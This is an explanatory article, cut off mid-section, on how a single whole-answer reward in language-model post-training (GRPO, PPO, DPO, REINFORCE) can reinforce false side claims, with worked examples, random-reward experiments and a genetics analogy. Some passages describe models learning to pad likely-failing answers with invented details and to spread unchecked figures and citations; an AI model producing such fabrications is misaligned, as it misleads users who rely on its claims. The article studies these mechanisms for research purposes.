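# How one reward for a whole answer can reinforce the false claims in it

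## How does one score change every word of an answer?

A large language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then adjust it to give useful answers, a phase called post-training. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes an answer, something scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. The score is usually a single number for the entire answer. But an answer can contain a dozen statements, and one may be false while the others deserve the credit for a high score. That round of training then makes the false statement more probable along with the rest of the answer. It is harder to determine whether this makes false statements more common in the long run, which depends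 partly on how the algorithm applies the score to individual tokens.

A *policy* is the model viewed as a rule that takes the text so far and gives every possible next token a probability. A *rollout* is one response sampled from the policy during training. The software draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The *grader*, which assigns the reward, can be a person, a second model trained to predict people's judgments, or a program that compares the answer with a known solution. A *sequence-level reward* is one number for a whole response.

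### Where the score comes from

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current post-training into imitation of example answers, training on human preferences, and training on tasks where a program can check the result. The last two use rewards.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the older of these two settings. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI used it for its InstructGPT models. Labelers wrote example answers, and a language model learned to imitate them. Labelers then ranked four to nine responses to the same prompt, and a *reward model* learned from these rankings to output one number for any prompt and response. The difference between two responses' numbers represents the log odds that a labeler would prefer one to the other. Finally, OpenAI used an algorithm called PPO to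 train the language model to score well with the reward model, with a small penalty at each token for drifting from the starting model.

Reducing a rater's judgment to one score loses detail. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that raters typically judge a response through its sentences, for example by asking whether a claim is correct or whether the answer follows the instruction. But the reward model returns a single scalar. The ranking it learns from is the same whether a labeler noticed a wrong date and forgave it or never noticed it.

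Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training on mathematics problems where a response received 1 if its final answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not, plus a reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. For programming problems, test cases replaced the reference answer. DeepSeek deliberately placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning. A reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct is an *outcome reward*, and a chain of reasoning with a false step still receives the full outcome reward if the final answer is correct. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1's chains of reasoning averaged about 23,000 tokens on one set of competition problems, and the reward for all those tokens depended on a single judgment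 of correct or incorrect.

Training can also combine the two settings. DeepSeek did use reward models for general questions, and the helpfulness model scored only the final summary shown to the user. The training update still applied to the whole output, including the reasoning.

### The update, token by token

Suppose a user asks why the Eiffel Tower is taller in summer. The model answers that iron expands with heat and adds that the tower opened in 1899. The explanation is right, but the tower opened in 1889. The grader scores only the explanation, so the response earns a high reward.

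The rule that turns this reward into a change in the model is the *policy gradient*:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $J$ for the average reward that training is meant to raise, $x$ for the prompt, and $y_t$ for the token at position $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens. $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability the policy assigns to that token, given the prompt and the earlier tokens.

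Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) derive the formula in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The average reward is the sum, over every possible response, of the response's probability times its reward. There are too many possible responses to compute this sum directly. But the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so the gradient of the average reward can be estimated by averaging over a handful of sampled responses. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, which is why the update has one term for each token.

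Each term has two factors. The gradient of the log-probability is the direction in which to shift the parameters to make this token more probable in this place. The *advantage* $A_t$ is a number that measures how much better the result was than expected. The parameters move in the gradient's direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative, and the size of the advantage sets how far they move.

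In the simplest version, the multiplier is the reward. This is noisy because, if all rewards are positive, the update pushes up the probability of every sampled response, though less for bad responses than for good ones. Practitioners therefore subtract a *baseline*, roughly the expected reward, and use $A = R - b$. This does not change the average gradient, as long as the baseline does not depend on the token the model is about to choose.

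If the Eiffel Tower response earned a reward of 1 and the baseline was 0.25, the advantage is 0.75. The gradient for every token is multiplied by 0.75, including those for "expands", "heat" and "1899", regardless of which words earned the reward. Depending on the model's vocabulary, "1899" may be several tokens, and each gets the same multiplier.

An equal multiplier does not mean an equal change in probability, though. A language model computes a raw score for every candidate token and converts these scores into probabilities. The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the chosen token's own raw score is $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the token already had. If the model was almost certain to write "heat" after "iron expands with", say $p = 0.95$, there is only 0.05 left to push on. If it was unsure about the year and gave 1899 a probability of 0.3, there is 0.7. So in a single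 update the immediate push on the wrong date can be larger than the push on the words that earned the reward. (What remains after averaging over many rollouts is a separate matter.)

*Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) gives a useful way to write down what is going wrong here. Imagine that the response's advantage is the sum of contributions $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from its individual tokens. Nobody observes these contributions, and real answers may not decompose so neatly, but the assumption makes the bookkeeping visible. The update for token $t$ is then

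$$a_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_t + \Big(\sum_{\tau \neq t} a_\tau\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_t$$

where $\pi_t$ is short for the token's probability. The term with $a_t$ is the token's own signal. The paper calls the rest aliased credit, meaning credit that belongs to the other tokens. In the example the date contributed nothing to the score, so its $a_t$ is zero and the entire push on "1899" is aliased credit.

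### How the common algorithms set the multiplier

Several algorithms apply this kind of update to language models, and they differ in what they put in front of each token's gradient.

| Algorithm | Multiplier on a token's gradient | Equal for all tokens of one response? |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a baseline | Reward minus one baseline for the response | Yes |
| GRPO | Reward relative to other responses to the same prompt | Yes |
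| PPO with a critic | Estimate built from predictions made at each position | Generally no |
| DPO | One weight per pair of responses, with opposite signs for the two | Yes |

**REINFORCE** uses the formula above in nearly its original form. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, treat the whole response as a single action with a single reward. Their baseline is either a running average of past rewards or the average reward of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. They argue that modeling partial responses is unnecessary when only complete responses receive rewards. In their tests on preference data, REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2 to 20.3 percent in win rate, the share of comparisons a model's responses win. This supports treating all tokens alike in practice, but win rate also judges whole responses, so it could easily fail to reflect a single wrong date.

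**GRPO**, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), and DeepSeek used it again for DeepSeek-R1. For each prompt the algorithm samples a group of $G$ responses, 64 in the DeepSeekMath experiments and 16 for DeepSeek-R1, and collects their rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. The advantage of response $i$ is

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

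and every token in the response receives this number. Take a group of four answers to the Eiffel Tower question, of which only the one with the wrong date explains the effect correctly. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct explanation gets an advantage of about 1.73, and so does "1899". Each of the other three responses gets about −0.58. If one of them blames swelling ground for the extra height but gives the opening year correctly, then "1889" gets −0.58 as well. This group of samples pushes the wrong date up and the right date down.

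Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that GRPO's advantage is the same at every position in a rollout. In their reading, GRPO distinguishes good rollouts from bad ones but not good tokens from bad ones within a rollout, so preamble and filler get as much reinforcement as the decisive step. They attribute this mainly to the reward arriving only at the end, but that is half of the explanation, because their proof also needs a baseline that depends only on the prompt. With a different baseline, as in PPO, a reward that arrives at the end gives different advantages at different positions.

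Two parts of the full GRPO objective do vary from token to token. The first is clipping, which stops a positive advantage from raising a token's probability further once an update has raised it by more than a set proportion. The second is a penalty for drifting away from a *reference model*, an earlier copy of the policy. In the gradient that DeepSeekMath derives, the penalty adds $\beta(\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta - 1)$ to the advantage, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the token's probabilities under the reference model and the current policy, and $\beta$ was 0.04. For a token whose probability has doubled since the reference copy, this adds −0.02, which is tiny next to an advantage of 1.73. Both parts depend on how far a token's probability has moved, not on whether the token belongs to a true statement. With a sequence-level reward, GRPO's advantage itself is exactly the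 same for every token in an answer. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) and *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) both start from this shared advantage and propose ways to reweight it.

For **PPO**, or Proximal Policy Optimization, the same phrase is only an approximation. The grader's reward still arrives at the last token, and earlier tokens carry nothing except the small drift penalty. But PPO trains a second model, the *critic*, to predict the final reward from a partly written response. Leaving the drift penalty aside, each token before the last then has a prediction error of its own,

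$$\delta_t = V(\text{text including token } t) - V(\text{text before token } t)$$

where $V$ is the critic's prediction. At the last token the actual reward replaces the first of these predictions. PPO's advantage adds up the errors from position $t$ onward, shrinking each later one by a further factor of $\lambda$, a setting between 0 and 1.

Suppose the critic predicts 0.3 from the question alone, 0.9 after the explanation, and still 0.9 after the date. The final reward is 1. With $\lambda = 0$, only a token's own error counts, so the date gets an advantage of zero, as one would want. With $\lambda = 1$, the errors add up to the final reward minus the prediction just before the token, so the first word of the explanation gets 0.7 and the date gets 0.1. Had the date come first, as in "The tower, which opened in 1899, grows because", the prediction before it would still have been about 0.3,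 and the false date would have received the same 0.7 as the start of the explanation.

High settings of $\lambda$ tend to work better in practice. Ahmadian and colleagues found that the reward PPO reached fell steadily as they lowered $\lambda$ from 1. In DeepSeek's comparison on a mathematics benchmark, PPO scored well below GRPO at the common default of 0.95 and close to it at 1.0. At 1.0, the final reward enters every token's advantage at full strength, and the advantages differ only because the critic's prediction just before each token differs. A critic that had learned only the average reward for the prompt would give every token the same advantage, as GRPO does. How well real critics locate credit is an empirical question, but however well they do it, they add a lot of memory and computation, because a critic is usually about as large as the policy. Avoiding that was a main reason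 for GRPO.

**DPO** does without a grader during training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) starts from pairs of responses in which a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, and adjusts the policy directly, with no separate reward model. For each pair the update follows

$$\beta \, w \left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\right]$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $w$ is a number between 0 and 1 that grows when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. Each log-probability is again a sum over tokens, so every token of the preferred response goes up with weight $\beta w$ and every token of the rejected one goes down with the same weight. If a labeler picks the Eiffel Tower answer over the one about swelling ground, "1899" rises with the same weight as "expands", although nobody ever gave either answer a score.

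## Does equal credit make an irrelevant false claim more likely?

Equal credit can make an irrelevant false claim more likely in any one update. The update on the four answers above made "1899" more likely and "1889" less likely only because the one answer with a correct explanation happened to contain the wrong year. But training samples many answers to the same question, and in other groups the well-scored answer will contain the right year. The long-run effect depends on the average of these updates and on how far a single training run can stray from that average.

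### The average push on a token

Suppose every answer gives the date first, so it begins "The tower, which opened in" and the next token is the year. We treat each year as a single token. Let $h$ be the question plus these opening words. For each candidate next token $b$, let $z_b$ be its raw score and $\pi(b)$ its probability, and let $c$ be the baseline.

If the model sampled token $b$, the update changes $z_b$ in proportion to $1-\pi(b)$ times the advantage, as in the earlier calculation. If it sampled another token, the update changes $z_b$ in proportion to $-\pi(b)$ times the advantage. Probabilities sum to 1, so raising the probability of one year lowers the total probability of the others.

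Now let $Q(b)$ be the average reward of answers that continue from $h$ with $b$. The model picks $b$ a fraction $\pi(b)$ of the time and each alternative $a$ a fraction $\pi(a)$ of the time. With learning rate $\eta$, the average change in $z_b$ per sample is

$$\eta\left[\pi(b)\,(1-\pi(b))\,(Q(b)-c)\;-\;\pi(b)\sum_{a\neq b}\pi(a)\,(Q(a)-c)\right]$$

The first term contains a piece $-\pi(b)^2(Q(b)-c)$. Moving it into the sum makes the sum run over every token, including $b$. The baseline then cancels, because the probabilities add up to 1, and what remains is

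$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_b]=\eta\,\pi(b)\,\big[Q(b)-V\big],\qquad V=\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a)$$

$V$ is the average reward over everything the model might write at this point, which PPO's critic is trained to predict. So a token becomes more likely on average only if answers that contain it get a higher average reward than answers with a different token in the same place. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a closely related result for GRPO-style updates: for small learning rates, the change in a token's log-probability is about the learning rate times the difference between the token's advantage and the average advantage of the alternatives.

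Suppose the grader ignores the date, and the explanation that follows is right half the time whichever year the model writes. Then $Q$ is 0.5 for both "1899" and "1889", and $V$ is also 0.5, so the expected push on the false date is zero. The large single-sample push in the previous section was all aliased credit, which averages out over many samples.

The expected push on the true date is also zero. If a model starts out writing the false date, 1899, in 30 percent of its answers, training will not on average make it write that date less often, even if its explanations improve.

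This result assumes that the year does not affect the rest of the answer in a way that changes the reward, for example by leading the model into a worse explanation. It also assumes that the earlier text is fixed, so it does not cover cases where false claims and good content tend to occur in the same answers, which the next section discusses. The derivation did not account for GRPO's group mean including the response's own reward, but the result is still zero because none of the rewards in the group depend on the year.

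### Four answers

In a small example of this cancellation, the model gives four answers to the Eiffel Tower question, two with a right explanation and two with a wrong one. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so GRPO's advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The model is undecided about the year and gives the wrong one with probability $p = 1/2$.

We can treat the log-odds of the wrong year, $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, as the parameter that training adjusts. It is 0 when the two years are equally likely. Each answer contributes its advantage times $1-p$ if it has the wrong year, or its advantage times $-p$ if it has the right year. The update to $\ell$ is $\eta$ times the average contribution of the four answers. If two of the four answers contain the wrong year, they are equally likely to be any of the six possible pairs.

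| Where the two wrong dates fall | Number of ways | Change in the log-odds of the wrong date |
|---|---|---|
| Both in rewarded answers | 1 | $+\eta/2$ |
| Both in unrewarded answers | 1 | $-\eta/2$ |
| One in each kind | 4 | 0 |

In the first row, for instance, the two wrong dates contribute $+1 \times 0.5$ each, and the two right dates in the failed answers contribute $-1 \times -0.5$ each. These contributions add up to 2, and dividing by the four answers gives 0.5.

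The group will not always contain exactly two wrong dates. Of the sixteen possible patterns of right and wrong years, six leave the log-odds unchanged, eight move them by a quarter of the learning rate, and two move them by half the learning rate. For every pattern that raises the log-odds, another lowers them by the same amount. Either of the first two rows of the table would therefore be misleading on its own, since training makes the false date more likely in the first and less likely in the second.

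### How a run can settle on the wrong date anyway

A zero average does not mean that nothing happens. Each time the question comes up, the log-odds take a small step in a direction decided by luck, and the steps accumulate. This is a random walk without a preferred direction. The typical size of one step (its standard deviation) is

$$\eta\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{G}}$$

for a group of $G$ answers with GRPO's normalized advantages. For four answers and an undecided model it is $\eta/4$.

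After $n$ visits to the question, the log-odds have typically moved about $\sqrt{n}$ times the size of one step from where they started. Suppose $\eta$, the step on the log-odds, is 0.2. This differs from the learning rate set in training software, which acts on billions of weights at once. After 400 visits with groups of four, the log-odds have typically moved by about 1, which takes the probability of the wrong date from 50 percent to roughly 73 or 27 percent. With groups of 16, the typical move is half as large, and the probability ends near 62 or 38 percent.

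The steps shrink as the model becomes more certain. At $p = 0.99$ the typical step is about a fifth of its size at 0.5, mostly because 96 percent of groups of four then contain the same year in every answer, and such a group doesn't change how likely the model is to give that year. So a run that has reached the false date by chance tends to stay there for a long time. It can still move back, and a second run from the same starting model could just as easily end at the true date. The average log-odds over many runs don't change, but a developer usually releases the model from one run.

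This shrinking comes from using plain gradient steps, though. Chen and colleagues model training with a rule that divides each token's push by the token's probability, and the same calculation then gives steps that grow near 0 and 1. Practical optimizers also rescale gradients, so real behavior probably lies somewhere between. One of Chen and colleagues' results does not depend on the scaling. For a choice between two options with random rewards and no clipping, the model becomes more decided on average when the likelier option has a probability below about 0.82, and less decided above that. An undecided model therefore tends to favor one option, but has no average tendency to become certain.

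If the grader slightly preferred true dates, the effect of that preference would grow in proportion to the number of updates, while random drift would grow only with the square root of that number. Halving the learning rate and doubling the number of updates would leave the effect of the preference unchanged but halve the variance of the drift. Larger groups also reduce drift, while repeating a small set of prompts increases it because the same date's probability is changed many times. In a large and varied set, each obscure fact may come up only once or twice, so its probability barely changes. A penalty for moving away from the reference model also limits drift, but it pulls the date's probability back toward its original value whether or not the date is true.

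### Training on random rewards

None of the experiments here tested this directly by counting false dates over many training runs. But several groups have trained models on random rewards. Every part of an answer is then like the ignored date, because no token has a higher expected reward than its alternatives.

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, with GRPO and decided each reward by a coin flip. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4 percent, compared with a rise of 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. The result also held when only 30 percent or 0.1 percent of responses received a reward, but not when none did. Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or got worse under the same random rewards.

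At first, this seems to contradict the zero average. Shao and colleagues point out that if most rewarded answers are correct, then most penalized answers are correct too, and the pushes cancel. The result therefore can't be explained by most of the rewarded answers being correct.

Without clipping, GRPO's cap on how far an update can push a token's probability, their runs look much more like the random walk. Training gave no robust improvement over 650 steps, and accuracy rose with some random seeds and fell with others. Chen and colleagues also saw something like a random walk, with clipping on, when they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on harder competition problems. After 20 passes through the data, accuracy had fluctuated without improving much. Their setup had no penalty to keep the model close to the reference model.

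*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) trained OLMo 3 models on random rewards, using either 100 mathematics prompts repeated many times or 10,000 mixed prompts. With the mathematics prompts, a fine-tuned model's accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, fell from 86 percent to about 32 percent in 400 steps. Its scores for general knowledge and instruction following dropped by only two or three points, and its output became slightly more predictable. With the mixed prompts, the output became less predictable and every score collapsed at around step 400.

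Clay and colleagues explain the narrow result by repetition: the model samples its most likely answers most often, so these collect the most accidental rewards and the model sharpens toward them. This can't be the full explanation with a group baseline, because the most likely answers also collect the most accidental penalties. It also doesn't easily explain the size of the drop, since a model that is right 86 percent of the time should mostly sharpen toward right answers. A random walk on 100 heavily repeated prompts explains at least as well how a model can become both more certain and less accurate. The two sets also differ in subject as well as size, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, the result shows that training with no information in the reward can do a lot of damage.

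### Length, clipping and shared parameters

The average push on an ignored date is zero because, given the text so far, the number that multiplies its gradient does not depend on which date the model wrote. In real training, that number can come to depend on the date in several ways.

GRPO as first published averages over the tokens in each response before averaging over responses, so each token's contribution to the update is divided by the length of its response. Swapping 1899 for 1889 doesn't change the length, so the net effect is still zero. But mentioning a date at all does change the length.

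Suppose the model has given a wrong explanation and will get an advantage of −1. If it stops at 40 tokens, each token gets −1/40, or −0.025. If it adds a ten-token aside about the opening year, each token gets −0.02. The first token of the aside therefore gets a smaller penalty than an end marker would have in its place, and on average the aside becomes more probable even though the grader ignores it. After a correct explanation, with an advantage of +1, the same arithmetic favors stopping. Dividing by length therefore encourages padding, such as an invented detail, when an answer is likely to fail and discourages it when the answer is likely to succeed.

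Shen and colleagues describe the same bias in incorrect responses, where a long response receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that incorrect responses tended to be longer than correct ones when Qwen3-1.7B-Base was trained with GRPO. The bias would produce this difference, but harder problems also lead to longer attempts.

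How much this matters is disputed. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the effect on GRPO as minor because positive and negative contributions roughly balance within each step. But that balance concerns the group's total. If the model can tell from its own text that an answer is going badly, it can still learn to pad those answers and keep the good ones short.

The usual fix is a variant called Dr. GRPO, which drops the division by length. *VL Norm* (2025) calculates that Dr. GRPO's expected gradient is a constant multiple of the true policy gradient. Another variant, DAPO, gives every token equal weight by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group. But *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) shows that the balance between upward and downward pushes then depends on whether the well-scored or the badly scored answers are longer on average.

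PPO and GRPO often make several small updates from one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these updates can push a token's probability. The common setting of 0.2 stops upward pushes at 20 percent above the probability the token had when the model wrote the response, and downward pushes at 20 percent below it. If the model gives the wrong date a probability of 0.7 and the right date 0.3, a lucky reward can raise the wrong date to 0.84 before clipping stops it, but can raise the right date only to 0.36. The downward limits favor the rarer date, so the net effect is harder to work out.

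Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, separate the two limits' effects on entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens. For small steps with random rewards, they show that the unclipped part of the update leaves entropy unchanged on average, in line with the zero derived above. The upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. When both are set to 0.2, the upper limit has the larger effect, and in their experiments random rewards made Qwen, Llama and OLMo models all more predictable.

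The direction of clipping's effect depends on one token already having most of the probability at most positions, as happens in trained language models. In a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct model, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78 percent of positions before training and at 92 percent after 360 steps. Clipping had no such effect in a freshly initialized model, which spreads its probability almost evenly across tokens. In the Eiffel Tower example, clipping therefore favors the date the model already gives most often, which reinforces a wrong date if the model usually gives it and helps to remove one it rarely gives.

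Shao and colleagues proposed clipping as the reason for their gains. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, without running it. Its answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28.0 percent for answers without code. Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65 to over 90 percent. The rewards did not favor code, so on this account clipping amplified a habit that was already common and happened to be useful. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the 2025 version of the paper, but presented clipping as the explanation in the abstract of the February 2026 revision.

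Chen and colleagues disagree. Clipping affected at most 0.2 percent of tokens in their runs, and they calculate that the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Switching clipping off often improved accuracy in their experiments, and switching it on sometimes reduced accuracy. They also saw gains in a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model.

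The factor of 17 compares the typical sizes of the unclipped part and the clipping correction, so it doesn't show which has the larger effect over many updates. Under random rewards, the unclipped part has no consistent direction, so its accumulated effect grows with the square root of the number of updates. The effect of a small bias that always points the same way accumulates in proportion to the number of updates, so at a ratio of 17 it would catch up after about 17², or roughly 300, updates. Whether the clipping correction is that consistent is an empirical question.

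Their own explanation also has a gap. They measure how much credit random rewards take away from correct answers, compared with accurate rewards, and find that the loss is smaller for strong models. But the expected loss in their formula exactly equals the credit that accurate rewards would have given, so correct answers get zero credit on average, however strong the model is. This can explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

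Some of the improvement may not come from learning. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this debate, notes that Qwen2.5-Math-7B can reconstruct 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60 percent, while a Llama model can reconstruct only 3.8 percent. This suggests that Qwen saw the problems during its earlier training. The gains also largely vanished on a competition held after that training. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) therefore argues that random rewards activate memorized answers. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu include *Spurious Rewards* in a comparison meant to show discrepancies between papers' reported scores and official or standardized results. Shao and colleagues themselves found that making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training.

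*Checking the Checkers* leaves the cause open, which seems right. For false claims, the rise of code reasoning is more informative than the accuracy scores, because it shows that a habit can spread widely through training even when the reward does not favor it, provided the habit was already common.

**Shared parameters.** The derivation treated the scores at $h$ as numbers that only this one choice can change. In a real model, all choices depend on the same weights. An update made for one token changes the probabilities of others, in the same answer and in answers to other questions. To first order, the log-probability of the false date changes by

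$$\eta\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\text{date})\cdot\sum_{t}A_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_t$$

where the sum runs over all the tokens in the batch and the dot measures how far two directions in parameter space agree. The date's own term averages to zero. The other terms need not, because some of those tokens do affect the reward.

Suppose that graders like explanations with exact figures, such as the number of centimeters by which the tower grows. Training then makes exact figures more likely in explanations. If the model uses some of the same weights to produce exact figures wherever it writes, it will also give more opening years, attendance numbers and citations that nobody checks. Some of these will be wrong, even though the reward that any particular false date received did not make that date more likely. This effect isn't noise, so averaging over more samples does not remove it.

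Experiments show that training on some prompts can affect a model's responses to others, but they have not yet shown this for factual claims. When Clay and colleagues trained a model on 100 mathematics prompts, its performance fell across a whole benchmark of other problems. When they trained on the broad set, the model's fit to mathematics, code and instruction-following text deteriorated together, both on prompts it had trained on and on new ones. Shao and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for any response containing the word "python", and within 20 steps more than 99 percent of its answers used code. They chose that reward deliberately, but the result shows how quickly a general habit can form. A habit of inventing dates could plausibly form in the same way, though this remains an inference.

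### A theorem that errors always grow

*AGENTICRAG-R1* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a model to search for documents and reason over several steps. Its appendix includes a theorem meant to show that rewarding only the final answer steadily amplifies erroneous steps, even those that make success less likely. The paper offers this as a reason for its finer-grained rewards. But if the average push on an irrelevant error is zero and the average push on a harmful one is negative, the theorem must be wrong or must mean something narrower.

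The proof starts from the standard policy gradient, which is an average over all responses. It spreads the final reward $r$ evenly over the $T$ steps, so that each step receives $r/T$. Then it singles out one response that contains an erroneous step and earned a positive reward, and writes down the update for that step alone:

$$\Delta\theta=\mu\,\frac{r}{T}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi(\text{error})$$

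where $\mu$ is the learning rate. A small step in this direction raises the probability of the error. Up to here the argument is correct, and it is the same single-sample effect that pushed up "1899".

Jiang and colleagues extend this to many iterations by multiplying the size of one such push by the number of iterations $K$, and they conclude that the error grows monotonically. That would follow if every iteration sampled the error and rewarded it. But the model sometimes takes a correct step at the same point, and their calculation leaves out these responses. When one of them earns a reward, the correct step becomes more likely and the error less likely.

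For example, suppose the model makes the error in half its responses, and reaches the right answer in 40 percent of responses with the error and 80 percent of those without it. Suppose also that training uses no baseline, so failed responses have no effect. Of 1,000 responses, 200 contain the error and earn a reward, and each raises the error's log-odds by half a unit. Another 400 contain the correct step and earn a reward, and each lowers them by half a unit. The total is 100 units up and 200 down, so the error becomes less likely even though, as the theorem states, each rewarded response containing it raised its probability.

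According to a footnote, the proof ignores the group-relative advantage "for simplicity". This matters less than the missing competitors, since the example gives the same direction with or without a baseline, but it does affect chance drift. Suppose the error has a probability of 0.95. In about 81 percent of groups of four, every answer then contains the error. Without a baseline, each of these groups makes the error more likely if it earns any reward, and only the occasional group with a correct step makes it less likely again, by a larger amount. If training stops before enough of those groups appear, the error ends up more likely than it was at the start. With GRPO's baseline, the four advantages add up to zero, so a group in which every answer contains the error doesn't change the error's probability. The theorem therefore comes closest to describing a real risk when training has no baseline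 and the correct step is rare.

Jiang and colleagues' second theorem concerns errors that the model has noticed and deleted from its working memory, so that they can no longer influence the answer. They show that the expected update for such a step is zero because the reward does not depend on it. Even without deletion, the same argument applies to every step that makes no difference to the reward, including an opening year that the grader ignores.

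Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion from Jiang and colleagues, and their calculation does include the baseline and the alternatives. They divide chains of reasoning into correct and incorrect ones. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a correct chain ends in the right answer, $\beta$ the chance that an incorrect one does, $p_c$ the share of correct chains and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. For large groups, the average GRPO advantages are

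$$\frac{(1-p_c)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for correct chains},\qquad \frac{-p_c(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}\ \text{ for incorrect ones}$$

With the numbers from the example above, these are about +0.41 and −0.41. Training favors correct reasoning on average as long as it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does, even though many incorrect chains receive the full reward.

Wen and colleagues' conclusion that the share of correct chains rises monotonically is also too strong. Their result describes an average over very large groups, and smaller groups add the drift described above. It also treats all incorrect chains alike, and their definition counts a chain as incorrect even if its only flaw is a false remark with no bearing on the solution. Such a chain may reach the right answer as often as a flawless one. If it does, $\alpha$ equals $\beta$ when only these two kinds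 of chain are compared, and the reward does not favor the flawless one.

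## How can a false claim spread by occurring alongside good content?

The expected push on an ignored date is zero as long as the text before the date stays the same, but training changes that text too. If the kinds of answers that earn high rewards also tend to contain false claims, training makes those claims more common along with the answers. Biologists call a similar effect in genes *hitchhiking*.

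### Hitchhiking genes

A chromosome carries many genes in a row, and parents pass on long stretches of it in one piece. Offspring who inherit a mutation therefore usually also inherit the variants next to it on the chromosome where it arose. If the mutation lets its carriers have more offspring, these variants become more common too, even if they have no effect on survival, and sometimes even if they are slightly harmful.

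Recombination limits the effect. When an organism makes egg or sperm cells, matching chromosomes swap segments, so the favored mutation can end up next to different genetic variants. The farther apart two sites are, the more often a swap separates them.

Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, calculated how strong the effect is for neighbors that make no difference to survival. (The term usually goes back to their paper, but Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, notes that Kojima and Schaffer had introduced it in 1967.) In their simplest model, the favored mutation first appears in one individual out of $N$ and raises its carriers' reproduction by a proportion $s$. At a nearby site, this individual has variant $a$, while the rest of the population has a mixture of $a$ and $A$. In each generation, recombination separates the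 two sites with probability $c$. By the time everyone has the mutation, the frequency of $A$ has fallen to about

$$\frac{c}{s}\,\ln N$$

times what it was before, as long as this number is small. The mutation needs roughly $\ln N / s$ generations to spread, and in each of them $A$ has a chance of about $c$ to get onto a chromosome that carries it.

In a population of one million, if the mutation gives a 10 percent advantage, $A$ falls to 1.4 percent of its former frequency when the recombination probability is 1 in 10,000, to 13 percent when it is 1 in 1,000, and to 51 percent when it is 1 in 200. Variant $a$ becomes more common in all three cases only because it happened to be on the chromosome where the mutation arose.

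### Wrong bits on the Royal Road

Computer scientists ran into the same problem with *genetic algorithms*, which keep a population of candidate solutions, copy the better ones more often, splice pairs together and occasionally flip a random bit. Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested one in *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?* (1993) on the Royal Road, a problem they had designed to suit it. Each candidate is a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block of all ones adds 8 points to the candidate's score, and any other block adds nothing.

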